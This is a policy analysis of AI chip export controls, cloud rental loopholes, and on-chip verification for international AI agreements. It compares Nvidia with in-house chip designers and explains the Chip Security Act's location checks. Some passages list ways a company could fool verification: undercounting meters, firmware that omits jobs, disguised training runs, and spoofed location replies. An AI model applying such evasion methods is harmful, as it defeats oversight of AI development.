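Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. In 2024 Reuters found at least 11 organisations in Chinese tender documents that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as the provider, though they went through Chinese intermediaries. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model now shows signs of training on a newer generation of Nvidia chips that the US bans from export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the publication that some of this training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

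The US restricted such rentals in November 2026. BIS (2026) described the purpose of its rule as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main provisions:

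- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
- Computing is significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work as a unified whole.
- The rule also applies when someone later puts chips to this use, even if that person had no part in the original export.
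- Data centres that already provide this much computing must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027.

A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H200s. An Ironwood TPU has a TPP of about 36,900, so 325 of them, less than 4% of a full Ironwood machine, would reach the limit.

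This limit is low for a hyperscaler. Cloud companies link their data centres to move work between them and keep copies of data, and the rule may treat the linked centres as one site. A company could then exceed the limit by renting Chinese customers a few dozen chips in each of ten countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

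The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts US-headquartered companies that receive or use the chips there, although the exporter has to report these transactions. Microsoft could install AI chips in its own Malaysian data centre under the exemption, while a Malaysian company buying the same chips would need its supplier to get a licence. This favours companies that keep custody of their chips, and Google would lose the advantage if it sold a TPU system to a local operator.

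Nvidia probably has much more to lose from the rule than from its halted H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. That would be 10% to 14% of data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Kress expected unmet demand for newer chips to offset any loss. No comparable estimate exists for what AWS, Azure or Google Cloud earn from Chinese customers abroad.

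A verification feature could help companies comply. An operator in Singapore might use signed usage records to show that its Chinese customers had used fewer than 760 H200s' worth of computing. But a chip's records wouldn't show who owns the company renting it, so the operator would still have to check its customers' identities. The hyperscalers already keep the necessary billing records and could comply without the feature. Operators that buy chips have a greater need for it, which gives merchant vendors a reason to build it.

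Congress has considered going further. Introl reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The act would close what supporters call the cloud rental loophole. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Bills that have not become law by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that they are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China.

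If cloud companies have to report on Chinese customers, those customers have a reason to rent elsewhere whether or not the chip has a verification feature. Adding the feature would then lose the companies little additional business.

### European buyers

European customers worry that the US government could obtain their data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities require US companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. He could not, though he said such a transfer had never happened. European officials also worry that the US government could order an American company to cut off a service.

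Cloud companies have responded by offering more local control. AWS has built a European Sovereign Cloud, which it runs separately from its other regions with staff who live in the European Union. AWS's AI Factories give customers physical control of the machines. Selling chips outright gives customers even more control.

Amazon's public case for selling Trainium fits this demand. Curry (2026), in *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips*, reported in June that Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, had discussed possible sales at a technology event in Paris. DeSantis said that Amazon was always looking for ways to reach more customers. Curry expects interest from businesses that want their own data centres and smaller data-centre operators. Some of these buyers would want to keep their computing under local control.

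A chip that sent usage data to the US government would undermine the selling point of local control. Suppose a German hospital group buys Trainium systems so that no American company can see how it uses them. Even a monthly total of operations would show the US government how much AI work the group does. The group also couldn't rule out that future firmware would report more, and a US court could order Amazon to keep such a change secret.

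The cost could be large for a company that sells many chips abroad. Morgan Stanley's forecast suggests Google might sell 1.6 million TPUs in 2027. Suppose that a fifth go to buyers outside the United States and that one in ten of those would go unsold if the chips reported to the US government. Google would lose 32,000 sales at a margin of $6,750 each. That would cost it $216 million, or $135 for each of the 1.6 million chips, which is more than the $100 a chip gained from regulators or customers in the earlier example.

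### The Gulf as a counterexample

Some foreign customers accept American oversight. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examined four large AI projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About 400,000 would go to US companies operating there and 100,000 to G42, an Emirati AI company. Chavez expected the export licences to require logs, audits and US inspection rights.

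G42 had already accepted conditions in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's data centres, and G42 agreed to check customers' identities to exclude Chinese organisations. G42 also removed equipment made by Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, though the agreement did not require this.

The UAE needed US licences to get the chips, so refusing oversight could have left it without them. Most buyers in Western Europe do not need a licence unless they have a Chinese parent company. The US government therefore has less power to make them accept inspections, and a seller that voluntarily added a reporting feature would be asking them for a concession and offering nothing in return.

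Terms also differ within the Gulf. AWS is due to run the cloud systems in its Saudi project with HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company. HUMAIN will itself run separate data centres that use Nvidia chips, so Nvidia will not have custody of those machines. AWS could lose custody of the machines in its project if Saudi Arabia later asked for more independence. As of October 2025, neither project had a public security agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42.

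### Evidence that a joint body can check

A verification feature might be easier to sell if its evidence went to a neutral or joint body instead of the US government. The body could include experts from the seller's country, the buyer's country and any state that relied on the evidence. For the German hospital group, the chips might send an encrypted monthly total that only this body could read. The hospitals could inspect each message before it left the building, and the feature could not receive commands.

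The body would also need some control over firmware. Otherwise, a US court could order Amazon to sign a version that sent more information. A simple protection would be to make the chip accept new firmware only if both the designer and the joint body had signed it. This would slow emergency updates, and attackers could exploit a security flaw while the body was reviewing the fix.

The deal between Microsoft and G42 includes two small precedents for such an arrangement. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review whether both companies are meeting their commitments, and disputes can go to arbitration in London. Chavez notes that arbitration there gives Microsoft a remedy outside the UAE's courts. Both precedents show that a customer may accept outside scrutiny when it has a role in the process, though neither allows a third country to check how the companies use their chips.

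If a jointly checked feature left one in fifty of Google's foreign-bound chips unsold, instead of one in ten, the loss would fall from $135 to $27 for every chip in the original total. Some buyers might prefer a chip with the feature, because they could use it to show their regulators that they had followed a European rule on large training runs. But a buyer that wants nobody to see its usage would also object to a joint body.

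Washington might object too. The US government wants inspection rights in the Gulf so that it can detect misuse itself, and it may refuse to rely on a body it doesn't control. If a chip reported to both the joint body and Washington, foreign buyers would face the original problem again.

### Exposure compared with Nvidia's

The table compares the companies' known ties. The revenue figures are for different years, so they indicate only rough size.

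| Company | Own AI chips sold or rented in mainland China | Other business with China | Most likely way a verification feature could cost it money abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter of 2026, now halted | Sales to data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers | Lost hope of returning to China; refusals by other foreign buyers |
| Google | None announced | Advertisers (revenue undisclosed) | Refusals by foreign buyers of TPU systems |
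| Amazon | None announced | Sellers, suppliers and partner-run cloud regions | Refusals by foreign buyers of Trainium from late 2027 |
| Microsoft | None announced | About 1.5% of revenue in 2024, including partner-run cloud regions | Objections from foreign cloud customers |
| Meta | None | $18.35 billion from advertisers in 2024, 11% of revenue | Retaliation against its advertising business |

All four in-house designers are less exposed than Nvidia to a Chinese ban on trackable chips. Under the earlier assumptions, this advantage is worth about $100 to $130 a chip. It is worth almost nothing if Beijing intends to keep Nvidia out anyway, but would be worth several times more if China reopened its market and bought as much as it did in 2024.

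Microsoft and Meta probably have the least at stake, because neither plans to sell its chips. A European customer of Azure might dislike a chip that reports to the US government, but Microsoft could run that customer's work on other hardware. Meta earns a lot of money from China, but the Chinese government would have little reason to target it over a chip used only in its own data centres.

Google and Amazon both have little exposure to China but growing exposure elsewhere. If their chips sell well in Europe and the Gulf, refusing demands for local control there could cost them more than refusing such demands in China would cost Nvidia. It is unclear how many of Google's TPU systems are already outside the United States.

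## Companies that would be verifying their own AI development

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all train their own AI models and have close ties to other developers. If their chips reported large training runs to an outside body, some of those reports would be about the companies' own work. The companies therefore have a reason to leave out a verification feature, and a foreign government would have a reason to doubt the reports if they included one. This is probably the hardest objection to answer for anyone who expects more from in-house designers than from Nvidia.

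### What each company would disclose

The earlier formula for the return per chip accounted for customers who object to disclosure, but not for what competitors could learn about the designer's own training runs. If disclosure cost a company $100 million in its own AI business, spread over 2 million chips, the loss would be $50 a chip. That would turn the renter's $40 gain in the example into a $10 loss.

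But the feature discloses nothing until someone uses it. A company may mainly fear that governments will demand disclosure once its chips can provide it. If the feature raised the chance of such a demand by 10 percentage points, the expected cost would be $5 a chip, and the renter would still gain $35. Even without the feature, an agreement might require evidence through inspections, which could reveal more than the chips would.

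Google has the most to disclose. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs and gives that work priority access to them. It also owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and Anthropic is one of the largest outside users of TPUs. A verification feature on the TPU would therefore cover the work of two frontier developers, Google and Anthropic.

Amazon trains its own Nova models, but the largest jobs on Trainium probably belong to Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. OpenAI has also contracted for Trainium capacity. Verifying AI development on Trainium would therefore mostly expose these customers' work, and Amazon would lose some of its biggest users if they left.

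Microsoft has less to disclose through its own chip, Maia, because Maia runs finished models and Microsoft trained the first large model in its MAI family on Nvidia chips. A verification feature on Maia would reveal how heavily people use Microsoft's AI services but very little about training. The models Maia runs include those of OpenAI, in which Microsoft held a stake of about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

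Meta designs and operates the MTIA and is its main user. No outside customer has records that an inspector could compare with Meta's. But Meta trains its most advanced models on Nvidia chips, so a verification feature on the MTIA would disclose little that Meta needs to keep from competitors.

Nvidia has less to hide than Google. It also trains models, but it publishes many of them, and its business depends far more on selling chips. It isn't entirely neutral, because it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Its main concern would be losing customers who don't want their training runs reported, which the formula already counts as lost demand. Google would face the same loss and would also have to expose information about Gemini.

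The companies' public positions on oversight don't follow this pattern. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signatories. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Meta has the most complete control over its own chip, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Google signed the accord despite having the most to disclose.

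The accord commits companies to much less than a chip feature would. Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Google's auditor might satisfy Google's board and perhaps the US government, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept the findings.

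### Why one company's control weakens the evidence

Suppose that State B wants to check a Gemini training run in one of Google's data centres, using a usage meter built into the TPU. Google could mislead B in several ways:

- It could design the meter to undercount.
- It could sign firmware that leaves certain jobs out of the record.
- It could disconnect some machines from the reporting system, or open a server and extract its key.
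- It could write the training program so that it looked like other work.

As with Amazon's attestation reports, a valid signature would not rule any of this out. Google may be honest, but B would learn little more from the chips than from asking Google.

Suppose OpenAI trains a model on Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre. To hide the run, OpenAI and Oracle would both have to cooperate, and they might need Nvidia's help to make the chips' records match their false story. If each company had an independent 30% chance of refusing or leaking, a single company would keep the secret 70% of the time, but all three would keep it only 34% of the time.

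This advantage shrinks if the companies' own government is behind the deception. Baker and colleagues plan for a government getting the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user to work together against the verifier. The companies here, like Apple's suppliers, are all American, and Beijing might trust their joint evidence hardly more than Google's alone. Washington would have the same difficulty with Huawei, which designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models. The separation between companies is most useful to a verifier, such as a domestic regulator, that expects a company to cheat without its government's help.

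Another problem with integration is that outsiders may be unable to get hold of the chip. A foreign laboratory can buy an Nvidia chip, measure its speed and take it apart, but it cannot buy or rent Meta's MTIA. If the MTIA were twice as fast as Meta declared, Meta could account for every hour of a machine's time with permitted work and still have half of its capacity free. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with known ones, or scanning its circuits to work out how many operations it can do in each clock cycle. Both methods need samples of the chip. Google's sales of TPU systems help because a buyer could let a verifier test some.

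### Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's chips

Baker and colleagues call each of their six approaches a "layer", meaning a set of methods that could check compliance with an agreement on its own if fully built. A verifier that distrusts the chips could use the other layers. The table summarises their assessment.

| Layer | Does it rely on the prover's own chips? | What the verifier has to trust | Cost and preparation |
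|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Yes | The designer's keys, firmware and suppliers | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | No | Devices that both sides have examined | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned network parts |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | No | The sensors, and a small trusted cluster for analysis | Can fit existing chips, but may take millions of devices |
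| Whistleblower programmes | No | That someone who knows will speak up | Little preparation |
| Staff interviews | No | That people who lie will give themselves away | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | No | Its own agencies | Already in place, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The large advantage of the on-chip layer is that the chip handles the code and data directly, whereas anyone checking from outside has to infer what the chip did. But a flaw in the circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also found that chip companies rarely ask leading outside security laboratories to attack their products, and that designers face pressure to put speed and release dates ahead of security.

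If B wanted to use the on-chip layer with a designer it didn't trust, it would need to take away some of the designer's powers. The verifier could take over the authority to sign firmware once the designer's key was cancelled. The two sides could start up a compliant machine together, in a protected environment, and record the hashes that later attestation reports should contain. B would still have to find a way to confirm what is in the chip itself.

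Network taps sit on the connections between chips or servers and record a sample of the data passing through. They work only if the data is unencrypted or the verifier's equipment has the key. The fastest connections often run through proprietary hardware, so tapping them requires help from the company that designed it. A cloud company that designs this hardware itself could give that help without asking a supplier. Google, for example, designs its TPUs and their optical network as one system. Nvidia could do the same for its own network products.

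*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design that is meant to avoid the question of who makes the tap, since no single processor in it needs the trust of both sides. One device removes hidden signals from each packet of data and then hashes it. Another component changes the timing of the hashes so that nobody can use it to pass secrets to the verifier. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the cables so that the components one side doesn't trust can be monitored. The paper cites a 2026 survey which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

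Power sensors are simpler and can do the same job as the electricity meter in the earlier example. One sensor per chip would give the most precise figures, but one per rack would be enough if the verifier could accept a larger margin of error. A million chips in racks of 64 would then need about 15,600 sensors instead of a million.

In-house chips make it harder to check a declared job by rerunning parts of it on a trusted cluster. Code written for a TPU runs best on a TPU, but a verifier that distrusts Google's chips won't want to depend on them. Google could convert the code for other hardware. Software could also imitate the TPU, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using a real one, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

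The three layers based on people need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. Hiding a project of that size would take many accomplices. A company could still assign a small, loyal group to a secret run, and the number of people needed may fall as AI does more of the engineering.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would monitor safety practices, but they would also be well placed to notice a large undeclared training run. At Google or Meta, they could also follow the evidence from the training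 team to the data centre and the chip designers, because all three are part of the same company.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras without any new on-chip feature. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. Such a group could still be used to answer text requests but could not usefully join a large training run. This limit might suit Microsoft's Maia chips, which the company uses to run finished models, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

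### Open designs, sample inspections and a neutral data centre

The time needed is a strong reason to start with equipment outside the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that a new on-chip function would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, while separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work. These devices don't have to be fast, so a factory could make them with older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect. The estimate for separate devices is optimistic, since the report leaves open how much a large network of them would cost and how hard it would be to install.

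Open designs would help outsiders find flaws. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states publish the designs of verification equipment and pay rewards to anyone who breaks them. They argue that even great powers working alone would miss some flaws. Google would probably find it easier to publish the design of a network tap than that of a TPU, because the tap would contain few of Google's commercial secrets.

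To confirm that a company used the published design, inspectors can take a sample of chips, remove the layers one at a time and photograph each layer with a microscope, but this destroys the chips. How well sampling works depends on how many chips a cheater would need to alter.

Suppose Google wanted to hide a run on one full Ironwood machine of 9,216 chips, in a fleet of a million, and had to alter every chip in that machine. A random sample of 300 chips would have a 94% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million, plus the cost of the microscope work. But if ten altered chips were enough to defeat the whole system, inspectors would have to destroy about 259,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling wouldn't protect against cases where a single altered part is enough, which Harack and colleagues note could happen if, for example,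 the part let an attacker into a protected group of chips.

A jointly trusted data centre would deal with a different problem, which is how to test a company's files without taking them. Ansari traces this idea to the researcher Yonadav Shavit. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe, the two sides build and guard a data centre in a neutral place. It would work like this:

1. Equipment in the company's own data centre hashes the code, data and results of each job and sends the hashes to the verifier.
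2. The company later sends the files themselves, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there compare the files with the earlier hashes, so the company can't substitute a more innocent set.
4. They run the verifier's tests and release only the results, such as whether a run stayed below the limit.
5. They delete the files.

If a TPU made the hashes, B would again have to trust Google's chip, so network equipment that both sides had inspected could make them instead. If the automatic tests were inconclusive, human assessors could look at part of the material, perhaps after agreeing not to work for any government or major AI company for some years.

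The computers in the neutral data centre would also come from some manufacturer. Confidential computing is fast but requires trusting the hardware vendor, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, doesn't require that trust but needs far more computing. A company could also run the same job with several providers and investigate any differences in the results, which works as long as one provider is honest. This might suit Anthropic better than Google, since Anthropic already uses both Google's and Amazon's chips.

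Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both states trust "a tall order". Even if the states built one, it could test only the work that the company's equipment had recorded. Harack and colleagues ask how much a verifier should worry if a perfect verification system covers 80% of a state's hardware. TPUs make up roughly 80% of Google's own computing power, and the other 20% is about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a very large training run.

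### Whether companies would adopt a feature together

Suppose a good feature exists and two rival companies must each decide whether to adopt it. If both do, they can join an agreement they both want, which is worth 3 to each. If only one adopts, it exposes its work without getting the agreement and gets 0, while its rival gets 2. If neither adopts, each gets 1. The table gives the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

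| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Company does not adopt | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company should do what it expects its rival to do, because adopting yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival adopts, and holding out yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival holds out. It is therefore stable for both to adopt or for both to hold out. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, since both companies would prefer that both adopt but neither wants to go first. If *p* is the chance that the rival adopts, adopting is worth 3*p* and holding out is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so adopting is better when *p* is above one half.

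If the lone holdout gets 4 instead of 2, each company does better by holding out whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival adopts, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival holds out. Both companies therefore hold out and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to adopt isn't enough because each company gains by breaking it.

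| Payoff to a lone holdout | How likely the rival's adoption must be before adopting pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 2.8 | More than 83% |
| 3 or more | It never pays |

Governments could change this by giving every adopter a benefit worth 1.1, which would make adopting better in both versions of the game. Repeating the game could also help. Suppose the companies face the choice with each new generation of chips, and each would stop adopting for good if the other held out. Even with a holdout payoff of 4, both would keep adopting as long as they valued the next generation's payoffs at least a third as much as the current one's.

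Coordination gets harder as more companies have to join. If the agreement is worthwhile only when every company joins, and each has an independent 80% chance of adopting it, then for any one of the four in-house designers, the chance that the other three all adopt is 51%. If Nvidia and AMD must adopt too, the chance falls to 33%, which is too low for adoption to be worthwhile in the original game.

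The right version probably depends on the agreement. If companies only had to report large training runs, a holdout would gain some secrecy and perhaps a few customers, so a payoff of 2 seems reasonable. If the agreement limited the size of training runs, a holdout could build a stronger model while its rivals waited, so a payoff of 4 would be more realistic. Amodei has argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, even a limit might leave the companies with a coordination problem.

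Events in September 2026 fit the coordination version fairly well. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. The companies seem to have been waiting for others to move. But a statement is easy to make and can be dropped at any time, whereas a chip feature takes years to develop. ABC News noted that the slowdown proposals also depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government rules, which suggests that few expected to stop alone.

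The trust problem can turn the coordination version into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Google and Amazon both announce a feature, but neither can tell whether the other's reports are accurate. Each could collect the benefits of the agreement while secretly training more than it declared, for a payoff that might be 4. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that states that can't check each other may have to forgo agreements they would all like. Network taps and inspections therefore matter even to companies that sincerely want to cooperate.

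Coordination also carries a legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers. A joint decision to add a verification feature would not limit what customers can buy, but a joint limit on training might. Companies would face less legal risk by following a government standard. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

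### Reassurance as a motive

A company willing to slow down has a reason to want evidence about its rivals. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported private talks among AI companies about creating a new safety body, which would need a way to check its members. Trump described the voluntary accord on AI standards in similar terms, telling reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

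Google and Amazon would learn relatively little from a verification feature on their own chips, because they can already see roughly how much computing Anthropic uses in their data centres. They lack evidence about each other, and about Meta, Microsoft and developers that use Nvidia chips elsewhere. A feature on Google's TPU would reassure its rivals, but Google would benefit only if they offered similar evidence in return. Google might therefore agree to build one as part of a deal but see no point in doing so alone.

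A company can reassure regulators even if its rivals don't take the same step. The accord's text leaves open whether its steps will be written into law. A company with a working feature could show lawmakers that a narrow reporting rule was practical and perhaps avoid a broader one. If that made joint adoption worth 5 to each company instead of 3, a holdout payoff of 4 would no longer produce a prisoner's dilemma. Nvidia has this motive too, and it may have more to gain from the US government's trust than Meta does, because the government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips.

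## How chip-tracking rules fall on companies that run their own chips

Governments can also make tracking compulsory. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to show that AI chips sent abroad have not ended up in countries such as China. The Act covers only where chips are, so it would not reveal an unreported training run. But it comes close to legally requiring a verification feature, and it would affect companies that run their own chips very differently from companies that sell them.

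### The bill's progress through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a matching bill. The location verification requirement would have applied 180 days after enactment, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Later House versions gave companies more time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that allowed up to a year, as Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act to the House's annual defence bill, with the same one-year limit but a softer requirement. The committee's version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas under the amendment the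 Commerce Department would go only as far as its own study recommended.

Chow reported that the Act was due to be added to the defence bill in the Senate, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

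The two chambers then had to agree on one text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three export control bills. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to publish the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Huizenga's amendment is a useful guide to how the Act might work, but the final text could differ on any of the details below.

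### Which chips and methods count

The amendment covers hardware that US export rules already classify as advanced AI chips and computers, mainly under codes 3A090 and 4A090, if the maker designs or markets it for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The classification doesn't depend on whether the designer sells the chip, so a fast enough TPU counts just like an Nvidia GPU.

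The requirement would apply whenever someone exports a covered product, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country, even if no sale takes place. If Google ships its own TPUs to its data centre in Singapore, that is an export. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so if State A in the two-state case were the United States, the Act would produce no evidence about any chip in A's territory.

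Companies could comply in several ways:

- On-site audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable. The US company or its subsidiary must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.
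- Timed location checks that use a trusted server and secure software or firmware.
- Any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The amendment calls the regular statements "attestations", but a manager could write one from an inventory list, so they are quite different from the signed hardware reports that cloud companies use.

Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a shutdown function or a location check that needs new hardware, but it does not forbid either. Commerce could also keep a register of the location and current user of each chip abroad, and require designers and sellers to supply the information.

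Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", and that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive.

If President Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Commerce's task |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | Send Congress a study of possible methods |
| 27 September 2027 | Propose rules |
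| 31 December 2027 | Issue final rules and require a method for exported chips |
| 31 December 2028, then yearly for three years | Assess whether stronger methods are needed |

The first rules would have to use techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. Commerce could require stronger methods later, up to two years after completing an assessment.

### How a timed location check works

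A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Because the signal has to go out and back:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers in 1 millisecond is therefore within about 100 km of the server. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a fast radio link could answer in the same time from up to 150 km away, and a cautious verifier would use that larger figure.

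Delays make the result less precise because they can make a chip seem further away than it is, though never closer. Light takes half a millisecond to travel to a chip 50 km from the server and back. If signing the reply, passing through network equipment and following an indirect cable route add 4.5 milliseconds, the server measures 5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 500 km.

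The precision a verifier needs depends on the location. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, so even a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, which means the server is at most 1,000 km away, rules China out. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km, or a round trip of about a third of a millisecond), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not two neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced adversary might also fake a location. For example, someone who extracted a chip's key could put a small device near the server to answer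 in the chip's place while the chip ran in another country.

Transformer reports that a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. This suggests that a tracking system could use existing cloud servers as landmarks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a full system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if spread across a million chips. The institute also suggested that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

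Cloud companies have data centres in many countries and could host landmark servers cheaply. But Google could falsify the timings on its own servers, so they would be better for checking Nvidia's customers than for checking Google's TPUs.

### TPUs in Google's own data centre abroad

Suppose Google ships 100,000 TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore. Google is headquartered in the United States, and its staff run and repair the machines, so it could comply by regularly confirming that all the TPUs are accounted for. It already tracks them to schedule jobs and replace faulty parts. If preparing these confirmations cost $500,000 a year, that would be $5 a chip.

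Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could do the same for their own data centres abroad, including for the Nvidia chips they run there, because the amendment's test is who controls a chip, not who designed it. Oracle, which designs no AI accelerators, would therefore share the other hyperscalers' advantage under the Act.

Some arrangements would be harder to classify, such as an AWS AI Factory, where the customer controls the building. Commerce would have to decide whether AWS's control was secure enough for a written statement to suffice or whether it also wanted audits.

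The Act would give Google little reason to build location verification into TPUs for its own use, because Google could comply through paperwork. Commerce might reasonably accept Google's word, since it could punish the company under US export law for a false statement. A foreign government would have no such power over Google and would need better evidence.

### TPU systems sold to foreign buyers

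If Google sells a TPU system to a Malaysian company that runs it, Google no longer controls the machines and cannot rely on its own statement. If Anthropic instead bought the system and ran it in Malaysia, Anthropic could provide the statement because it is an American company. Google could keep control by running the system for the Malaysian buyer as a managed service.

Otherwise, the choice is probably between audits and timed checks. If inspecting a site costs $1 million a year, as assumed earlier, an audit costs about $31 per chip at a site with 32,000 chips but $1,000 per chip at a site with 1,000. Timed checks would be cheaper for small buyers.

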